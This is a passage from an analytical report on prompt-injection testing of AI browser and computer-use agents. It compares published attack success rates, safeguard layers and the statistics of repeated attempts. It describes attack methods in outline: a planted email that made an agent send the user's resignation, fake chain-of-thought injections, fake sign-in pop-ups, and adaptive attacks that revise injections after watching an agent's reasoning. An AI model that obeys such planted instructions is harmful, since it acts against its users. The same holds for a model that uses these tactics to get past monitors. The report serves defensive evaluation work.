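Without safeguards, an attacker with ten tries could succeed against Opus 4.8 in 63 percent of the scenarios. Mythos 5 did almost as badly and the smaller Sonnet 5 did best, so greater capability did not bring greater resistance. Turning thinking off lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 to 17.8 percent but slightly raised it for Opus 5 (to 4.3 percent) and Sonnet 5 (to 1.01 percent).

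Opus 5's attempt-level rate is four times Sonnet 5's, but attackers broke only two more scenarios. Sonnet 5's 12 successful attempts were spread across nine scenarios, which suggests that attackers occasionally got lucky. Opus 5's roughly 48 came from 11 scenarios, where attacks worked on average in more than 40% of attempts.

Claude Cowork always runs the probes, and Anthropic turned them off only to measure the model by itself. The 31.5 percent rate without safeguards therefore overstates the risk to users of Opus 4.8, and the difference between 31.5 and 0.08 percent overstates what auto mode adds to the probes. The system card gives no browser result for the probes alone. In a separate test on coding tasks, current probes lowered the rate for Opus 4.8 from 7.0 to 2.1 percent, which suggests that the action classifier accounts for a good part of the improvement in the browser.

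Anthropic designed the two layers to fail independently, so that an attack must defeat both. If the probe and the classifier each missed one attack in ten, only one in a hundred would get past both. More would get through if the same attacks tended to fool both layers. For example, if a user asks Claude to buy the best-reviewed kettle, both layers might miss a planted review that praises an inferior one, because the review looks like ordinary page content and buying a kettle matches the request. The browser results include at most one successful attack per model, which is too few to show whether the layers fail independently.

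Anthropic published no false-alarm rate with these results. A classifier that blocked every unusual action would also score zero, but users would soon switch it off. The extension remains on sale with the classifier running, so it presumably doesn't block that often, but readers can't weigh the benefit against the interruptions without figures for both.

### What zero successes can show

Press coverage of the July results was enthusiastic, though The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* pointed out that the zero rate holds only with auto mode turned on. Even then, a test with no successful attacks can only limit how high the true rate is likely to be, not establish that it is zero.

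Suppose an attacker would break a proportion *p* of all scenarios of a certain kind, and testers draw *n* of them at random. The chance that one scenario holds is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* hold is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. A high *p* makes a run of zero successes very unlikely. The conventional upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

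(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If attackers could break 2.3 percent of such scenarios within ten attempts, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successes one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives roughly the same percentage.

| Scenarios tested with no success | Highest true rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

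The top row uses the smallest possible size of the pilot's challenge set. If Anthropic made only 14 attempts on those browser-specific attacks, the true success rate could still have been almost one in five when the measured rate fell to zero. For Opus 4.8, where attackers broke one of 129 scenarios, the equivalent upper bound is about 3.6 percent.

The formula assumes independent trials, but ten attempts in the same environment have a lot in common, so it can't be applied to all 1,290 attempts to lower the bound for Opus 5 to 0.23 percent. When Opus 5 ran without safeguards, attackers broke 11 scenarios. They would have broken about 40 if their successes had fallen at random across the attempts. The zeros for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 can't be added together either, because all three models faced the same environments.

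The 2.3 percent also covers only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of scenarios, and it holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test. Anthropic may have selected harder attacks than most users will encounter, in which case the rate in ordinary use would be lower. A new technique could raise the rate, as happened with the November safeguards.

The July system card called the browser evaluation adaptive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, does not use that word for a very similar evaluation with 110 environments. It explains that Anthropic developed the attacks by testing them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then applied them to the newer ones. For the newer models, the evaluation is therefore closer to a static test, and the same document warns that static tests can give a false sense of security.

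If the July attacks had the same origin, that could help explain why they worked so well against Opus 4.8, the next model in the series. The zeros would then measure how well auto mode stops attacks that succeeded against an unprotected older model. Anthropic's browser results don't include a harder test, in which an attacker watches auto mode block an attempt and then revises the attack to look more like the user's task.

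### Fable 5 and the fallback models

Fable 5 is Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse. In the results published with the general release, it was the only one of the newest models with an attack success rate above zero, at 0.3 percent with full safeguards. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and described them all as low severity.

The September system card describes a model switch that could make the public version weaker. When a classifier flags a request to a Fable model as possibly involving hacking or biology, it can pass the session to another model, which is Opus 4.8 for hacking. With auto mode on, one of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5 succeeded in September (0.09 percent), and it succeeded after such a switch.

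With auto mode, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, released that month, in the same 110 environments. Without safeguards against injection, 29 attempts (2.64 percent) succeeded, in ten scenarios. Anthropic reports how often each model took over and how many attacks then succeeded, so readers can estimate separate rates.

| Model handling the session | Approximate attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate success rate |
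|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, after a hacking flag | 121 | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5, after a biology flag | 55 | 1 | 2% |
| Fable 5.1 throughout | 924 | 8 | 0.9% |

The sessions that switched may have contained harder attacks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the classifier meant to stop people from using Fable to hack seems to have increased the risk of hijacking, because it switches some sessions to a model that is much easier to hijack. An attacker might be able to cause the switch by adding text about hacking to a page. The attacks in this test came from work on Opus 4.7, so they were not designed to trigger it.

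The September results also show how much the rates depend on how the test is set up. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 29.7 percent without safeguards in July, and Fable 5 had 6.04 percent in September. Over the same period, the rate fell from 3.70 to 2.09 percent for Opus 5 and from 0.93 to 0.28 percent for Sonnet 5. Anthropic had changed the set of environments and allowed fallbacks, and it doesn't explain how much each change contributed. It upgraded the model again on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the September figures describe an earlier version.

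### What users now delegate

While the measured rates fell, Anthropic gave the agent more freedom. In the pilot, acting without approval was an experimental option. Anthropic's current user guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, describes automatic approval as the default in the version of the side panel that runs on Cowork. Claude carries out actions that screening classifies as low-risk and blocks or pauses the rest. Users can choose to approve every action instead.

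This reduces the burden on users that Willison worried about, because they no longer have to judge a long series of requests. But if both layers miss an attack, there may be no person watching. The action classifier now does a job that the pilot's default settings gave to the user, so its failure rate on new attacks matters more.

Anthropic has also relaxed its block on financial sites, which Claude can now open if the user gives permission. It still blocks adult and pirated content. The guide's list of prohibited actions includes stock trading and entering sensitive data, and some other actions, such as downloading a file, still require confirmation.

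The guide gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08 percent for Opus 4.8, with the caveat that "the risk is not zero". That figure appears to be the single success in 1,290 attempts from the July table. It doesn't measure the chance of an attack during normal browsing or the limit of what a determined attacker could achieve, though a user could easily read it as either.

In its guide, Anthropic still strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, process medical information or enter work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Yet in the general-release announcement, it promotes the extension for internal dashboards, older business systems and vendor portals, which the extension reaches through the user's existing logins. Many of these systems hold sensitive company data. The attack success rate in Anthropic's tests has fallen a long way since the pilot,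 but a single successful attack may now do more harm.

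## OpenAI's later agents: ChatGPT agent, Atlas and an automated attacker

ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator in July 2025. It kept Operator's visual browser and added a text browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that prompt injections could do more damage than before because the agent had all these tools at once.

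### Four tests instead of one

OpenAI had reported a single rate for Operator, on 31 scenarios. For ChatGPT agent, it separated the attacks by type and ran both versions of Operator on three of the four tests. It published the share of attacks that the agent resisted, converted here to attack success rates in the table.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
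| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 0.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 5% | 18% | 11% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation, visual browser | 22% | 25% | 20% |
| Theft of data the agent must first fetch, visual browser | 33% | 42% | 25% |

ChatGPT agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse than the o3 version at protecting data, a mixed result that a single average would have hidden. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases, so the difference between 22 and 20 percent could easily be due to chance. The low rate for the text browser may also reflect easier attacks, because OpenAI generated those examples synthetically but based the visual test of irrelevant instructions on red-teaming scenarios.

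These rates are for the model alone. The product also had monitors, confirmations and watch mode, but OpenAI published no recall figure for the monitors and no attack success rate for the whole system. To limit the damage from a successful attack, OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory and restricted the terminal's network access mainly to downloading images and certain datasets.

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with an agent mode. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to the July system card for information about prompt injection. That card covered ChatGPT agent, which used a remote browser, whereas the Atlas agent works in the user's own browser.

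### An attacker that rehearses

On December 22, 2025, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated attacker to find weaknesses in the Atlas agent. The attacker is a language model that writes a possible injection, such as an email, and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to revise the injection. The attacker repeats this process several times before choosing a final version.

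OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, making similar strategies more likely. This suits long attacks, whose outcome may be clear only after many steps. OpenAI says its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated red teaming had found simpler failures.

In OpenAI's main example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent came across the email and followed its instructions, sending the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing the reply.

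OpenAI also reported that the automated attacker had found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI did not describe or count these strategies, so readers cannot judge from the post alone how new they were.

### Why hidden reasoning helps

Suppose an injected email asks an agent to forward the user's tax documents, and the agent refuses. An attacker who sent the email to a stranger learns only that no documents arrived. An attacker who tests the email on their own account can also watch what the agent does. OpenAI's automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning as well, which might show that the agent refused because the sender's address was outside the company. The attacker can then change the address and try again.

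OpenAI doesn't disclose these full reasoning traces to users, so it expects its own attacker to have an advantage over outsiders. OpenAI also has access to the model's internals, knowledge of its defenses and a lot of computing power, but it has not published an experiment that isolates how much the reasoning traces help.

Researchers outside OpenAI have also found strong attacks. In its March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI described an attack on ChatGPT that external researchers had reported in 2025. In testing, it worked 50 percent of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. OpenAI's automated attacker and Ye and colleagues independently discovered the "fake chain-of-thought" attack, in which injected text imitates the agent's own reasoning so that the agent mistakes it for a conclusion it has already reached. Ye and colleagues' experiments on role confusion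 help explain why this attack works.

### The response loop

When the automated attacker finds a new kind of injection that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, focusing on attacks that the current agent fails to resist. Staff also study the records of those attacks to improve the monitors, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. OpenAI then releases the changes and the search begins again. OpenAI can also feed attacks seen in real use into this process.

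The December announcement followed one such cycle, in which OpenAI responded to a new class of attacks by giving all Atlas users a retrained model and stronger safeguards. With Operator, it had emphasized updating the monitor quickly. Retraining the agent should also help when the monitor misses an attack.

OpenAI does not expect this process to end. It compares prompt injection to scams, which continue because criminals adapt, and aims to make attacks progressively harder and more expensive. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quoted Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, who was more skeptical. Eriksen argued that automated searches can catch obvious failures but don't solve the underlying problem that these systems lack clear limits on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow.

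The December post doesn't report the attack success rate before or after the update, how many attacks the search found, or how long the fixes took. The resignation example is evidence that the attacker could find a serious weakness, but readers can't tell how much safer the update made Atlas.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published more figures in July 2026, when it introduced a stronger automated attacker called GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training it at the same time as a group of defending models. They rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them while completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new strategies. Earlier versions trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

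In browser tests modeled on agents like Atlas, the researchers let GPT-Red alter only a set part of the page, such as an advertisement or a comment. It usually received the user's latest message and could query the target a limited number of times, sometimes with a full record of the result.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human red teamers on a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and the humans in 13 percent. Part of this gap comes from querying the target before attacking. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could query the target first. They also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

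OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. After that, fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded in the same competition setting, even without the safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6 did much worse on other tests, for which the researchers had held back particularly strong attacks and whole categories of task. Between 11 and almost 50 percent of those attacks succeeded, though some of the apparent successes may be scoring errors.

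GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a close simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

### Automating the search from outside

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, but outsiders can build their own attackers. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tested one called AutoInject in *Learning to Inject*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. AutoInject needs no access to the target's internals or reasoning. It uses a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) to write extra text that makes a plain malicious instruction more likely to work.

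AutoInject runs the target agent and checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. Most early attacks fail, so these results alone provide little to learn from. A second model therefore compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed. AutoInject had up to 260 tries per case on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel.

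| Target model | Best handwritten template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.1% | 21.9% |

Meta-SecAlign-70B's developers trained it specifically to resist prompt injection. The researchers tested it on a small set of especially hard tasks, and the 21.9 percent figure is consistent with seven successes in 32.

Some of AutoInject's advantage comes from having more tries. On the banking tasks, it succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 36.6 percent of cases. Its small attacker model succeeded in 17.4 percent when it generated many attempts without learning from them or using the comparisons.

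A real attacker would rarely know whether a stranger's agent had finished its task, so the researchers also developed attacks against GPT-5-nano and reused them on other models without further feedback. The results varied widely. The attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.8 percent of the time in a test with eight combinations of task and attack, but only 1.7 percent of the time in another with 16 banking tasks. In the first test, the agent completed the user's own task 6.7 percent of the time, so a user might well have noticed a problem.

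AutoInject is good evidence that outsiders can automate the search for prompt injections with modest resources, at least against weaker models in simulation. It is much weaker evidence about commercial browser agents, because the benchmark it used, AgentDojo, has no browser. AgentDojo also could not test Claude Haiku 4.5 properly, because it is designed for agents that act immediately and the model consistently asked for clarification.

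### GPT-6 and Dots

OpenAI continued to use automated attackers in training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 0.21 percent of the time, down from 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training, so a test with other attackers is more informative.

The security company Gray Swan provided one, using 1,810 attacks from its public competitions on coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 percent for Astra, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure implies an average success rate of at least 0.57 percent per attempt, nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test.

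Most ChatGPT users got GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna instead of Astra. Bao Yilong (2026) reported in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn that, from October 7, most paid plans used Sol, while free accounts and the Go plan used Luna. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 2.87 percent of the time against Sol and 4.20 percent against Luna. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, Luna's rate was 20 times Astra's. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, so all these figures describe earlier versions.

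Astra also powered Dots when OpenAI launched them in September. Dots are agents that run continuously, handling email, Slack messages and recurring work, often without a new request from the user. This gives them more chances to encounter an injection. OpenAI tested them with a version of GPT-Red that knew the agent's rules for asking permission:

- **Many attacks at once.** In each of 100 trials, a dot received 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.
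- **Repeated revision.** In another 100 trials, GPT-Red revised one email after seeing the dot's responses and actions. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

The second test was clearly adaptive, unlike Anthropic's browser tests of auto mode. If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the formula for zero successes still allows a success rate of up to about 3 percent in such trials.

Human testers did find weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the rules on when a dot must ask for permission, but said it was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch. It judged the release acceptable because the attacks usually required extensive preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce. It gave no success rate for the human testers, so the published zeros cover only the automated attacks.

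### What other companies disclose

Companies also differ in what they choose to test. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the published results of four developers.

| Company and system | What it tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Browser: 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Known attacks through connectors | 3.7% |
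| Google, Gemini 3 | No injection test published | No figure |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Protective software on AgentDojo | 17.6% without it, 1.75% with it |

Anthropic's 31.5 percent is the highest rate in the table, but it comes from the most extensive testing. OpenAI's connectors test covered text from services such as email and calendars, not web pages in a browser. Even on those known attacks, the success rate rose from 0.2 percent for GPT-5.4 to 3.7 percent. Google claimed Gemini 3 had stronger resistance but gave no number. Meta measured protective software that developers can add to an agent, not a finished product.

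OpenAI has since disclosed Gray Swan results that include computer use, and it retired the connectors test because recent models almost always pass it. But none of the later results described here gives a separate rate for Atlas with all its safeguards running. Users also can't rank Astra against Anthropic's models by comparing 8.5 percent with the zeros for auto mode, because the two companies used different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts.

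## What persistent attackers achieve: competitions and repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Developers have published results for 1, 10, 15, 100 and 200 attempts, and public competitions let people try thousands of times. More attempts raise the chance of success, but the size of the increase depends on how much the scenarios vary in difficulty and whether the attacker learns from each failure.

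### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder reported attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. These results can be used to check the formula, which can predict the last two rates from the first.

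| Attempts | Predicted from the single-attempt rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The prediction is fairly close at 10 attempts and far too high at 100, because the formula treats all scenarios as equally hard. In practice, a few attempts are enough to break the easy ones, and further success there adds nothing to the total. The hard ones may hold out indefinitely. The right calculation gives each scenario its own success rate, *pᵢ*, and takes the average at the end:

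share of scenarios broken = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

If attacks never worked in 37 percent of scenarios and worked 7.5 percent of the time in the rest, the average success rate would be 4.7 percent. An attacker would break 34 percent of the scenarios within 10 attempts and 63 percent within 100, almost exactly as measured. Other combinations of success rates would fit too, so this doesn't show that 37 percent of the scenarios are unbreakable.

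Differences in difficulty can only lower the result relative to the simple formula, so the formula gives an upper limit for an attacker who keeps making attempts of the same quality. If the measured rate is higher, the later attempts were probably better than the first.

Gray Swan's benchmark used a fixed collection of attacks that had worked on several models, and nobody revised an attack after it failed. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Opus 4.5 that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better. One version of the benchmark also includes attacks typed directly by the user, and The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures come from.

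Two later tests of Claude Opus 5 show that the average success rate can be a poor predictor of how many scenarios a persistent attacker will break. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each scenario. In coding tasks, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, and in computer use 0.54 percent. At those rates, the formula predicts that the attacker would break about two thirds of the scenarios in each test. The attacker broke 13 of 40 in coding and 1 of 14 in computer use.

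The 0.54 percent computer-use figure is an average across 14 scenarios, but all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one scenario. Attacks there worked 7.5 percent of the time, so an attacker would need about 13 tries on average to succeed. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed.

### Claude as a computer-use agent

The automated attacker in these tests was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Anthropic had used it in November 2025, when it succeeded in 12 scenarios against Sonnet 4.5 but none against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.5 failed in four scenarios, or two with safeguards. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks.

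The next model, Opus 4.6, did much worse. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Stronger attacks may explain some of the increase from Opus 4.5.

These rates are less precise than their decimals suggest because the test had only 14 scenarios. A rate of 78.6 percent is 11 scenarios, and 57.1 percent is 8. Each scenario moves the rate by about seven percentage points, and a difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance.

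By the summer of 2026, the per-attempt rates were much lower for the newest models. The results below, all with extended thinking, come from Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The safeguards in these results are probes.

| Model | Attempts succeeding, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Attempts succeeding with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
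| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

The probes reduced the share of successful attempts by 28 to 54 percent, depending on the model. But they made no clear difference to the number of scenarios broken, which totaled 22 across the five models without probes and 25 with them. The small increase is probably chance. The probes would have made an attacker limited to one attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker with 200 attempts generally succeeded anyway.

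This result is weaker than the one in Anthropic's browser test, where auto mode stopped nearly everything, but the computer-use tests did not include auto mode's action classifier. Opus 5 is clearly better than Opus 4.8 on these 14 scenarios. However, one broken scenario in 14 is still compatible with a true share of up to about 30 percent for computer use in general.

### Two public competitions

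Competitions draw on hundreds of people, who can be more inventive than a single program. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

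The competition had 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent with simulated tools had rules to follow, such as keeping one patient's medical records from another. The organizers hid the models' names. Participants could chat with the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read. For every target behavior, they got every model to break its rules.

Planted instructions succeeded much more often than direct attacks, at rates of 27.1 and 5.7 percent. When the aim was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. The organizers calculated these rates by dividing successes by user sessions rather than by attempts. The overall average was 12.7 percent per session, but 3.4 percent per attempt (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts).

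Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One attack per behavior broke 20 to 60 percent of the behaviors, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behavior broke nearly all of them for most models. Later the same year, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 33.6 percent after ten attempts, a large improvement. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had retired the benchmark because its recent models resisted almost every attack in it.

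Dziemian and colleagues describe a 2026 competition that concentrated on planted instructions. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on these two models succeeded about twice as often in computer use as in tasks with text-based tools (1.1 against 0.6 percent for Opus 4.5, and 16.2 against 8.9 percent for Gemini). Across all the models, however, the rate was higher in the text-based tasks.

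Successful attacks on every model accumulated at a fairly steady pace as the attempts went on. Participants kept finding attacks that worked, even against the most resistant models.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model, so an attack that beats the strongest model is likely to work on many others. Attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker can practice on an open-weight model indefinitely without anyone noticing, but this result suggests that practice on a weak model is poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

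Some attacks also worked across tasks. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One participant submitted all the attacks based on that template, so one skilled person's discovery can matter more than thousands of ordinary attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks that have a single turn to work. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that most real attackers lack. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including those of beginners and early drafts of attacks that later worked, so they are not an upper bound on what the best participants could do. The success rate for someone who already had one of the 44 successful attacks on Opus 4.5 would be far above 0.5 percent.

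Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from a new round with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models. Anthropic helped develop it, along with other companies and the UK and US government institutes. The results below come from the Opus 5 system card.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

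One attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The simple formula predicts 38 percent for Sol after 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured rate, so the scenarios again differed greatly in difficulty. OpenAI reported 27.0 percent for Sol after 15 attempts using a different set of Gray Swan attacks, so the choice of attacks alone can evidently change the result by several points.

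### Attackers who learn from failure

In Gray Swan's benchmarks, testers replayed finished attacks. BrowseSafe++, from October 2026, measures what happens when an attacker revises them. The attacker's success rates rose steeply within 64 attempts, partly because there were more tries. The formula can help separate the effect of revision from that of repetition, since it gives the highest success rate that 64 attempts could be expected to reach if the attacks had not improved.

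The table applies it to the first-attempt rates that Chen and colleagues measured. The last column covers only attacks meant to change something such as a file or a message, not those meant to change the agent's answer.

| Model | Original injection, one try | Ceiling for 64 tries without improvement | Measured within 64 tries | Measured, attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
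| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the measured rate is far above the ceiling, so the revised attacks must have been better than the originals. The first-attempt rates are imprecise, since 0.49 percent of 1,024 tasks is only five successes. But even if GPT-5.5's true rate were twice as high, the ceiling would be 47 percent, well below the 65 percent measured. For the two Gemini models and DeepSeek, more attempts alone could explain most of the increase.

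Results from the original injections also poorly predicted which model would be most resistant to revised ones. On the first try, attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, and the success rate against Sonnet 5 was four times as high. After the injections were revised, Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant.

Attacks meant to change the agent's answer succeeded more often than attacks meant to change something else. Against Sonnet 5, the success rates were 40.57 percent and 7.90 percent of tasks, respectively. A false answer can still do harm, for example by recommending a fraudulent shop, but the user has a chance to check it before acting. The last column is more relevant for an agent that can send messages and alter files.

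Revising attacks matters less when the original attacks already succeed. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested defenses for web agents in November 2026 using pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in requests, security checks or permission requests. The pop-ups were meant to make the agent type into a fake login page, grant a permission or download a file. An attacking model that knew how each defense worked had up to ten rounds to adjust the pop-up. On average, 92 percent of attacks succeeded against both browser agents and computer-use agents.

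Most of that success did not depend on adapting the pop-ups. Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and without a defense, the fixed versions succeeded against them 89 and 92 percent of the time. Most defenses hardly lowered these rates. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. When SnapGuard protected the browser agent, fixed attacks succeeded 15.9 percent of the time and adapted ones 80.6 percent.

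Zhang and colleagues retrained another detector on their attack pages. Its failure rate on the fixed attacks in the browser agent fell from 87 percent to zero, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1 percent to 76.7 percent. It had apparently learned to distrust pop-ups in general.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined a wider range of defenses. Most of the twelve published defenses it covered had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content from a model. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and achieved success rates above 90 percent against most of them.

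Two of the defenses rely on prompting: one marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defenses, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2 to 96 percent. They also succeeded 71 percent of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of four separate detectors.

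Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defense could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their program also received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial product would normally keep private. The results are strong evidence against claims that these defenses are secure, but they don't estimate how often a real attack on a browser agent would work.

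The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every case in a selected group of scenarios and defenses. The automated search broke 69 percent of the same cases. People may no longer outperform automated attackers, since OpenAI's GPT-Red beat human red teamers by a wide margin in July 2026. But the automated attackers of 2025 missed weaknesses that people could find, and both companies relied partly on such attackers for the rates they published that year.

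### Do real attackers get this many chances?

In its system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as "deliberately permissive". The attacker can develop attacks on the same scenarios used in the test and gets many attempts at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know how the target has set up its agent and they risk being detected each time they try.

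A live bug bounty that Anthropic and Gray Swan held for the Sonnet 5 release tests part of this argument. For one week, expert red teamers competed for prizes by attacking several models whose names they did not know. The 11 new scenarios covered text-based tools, coding and computer use. The Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products.

| Model | Attempts succeeding in the bounty |
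|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |

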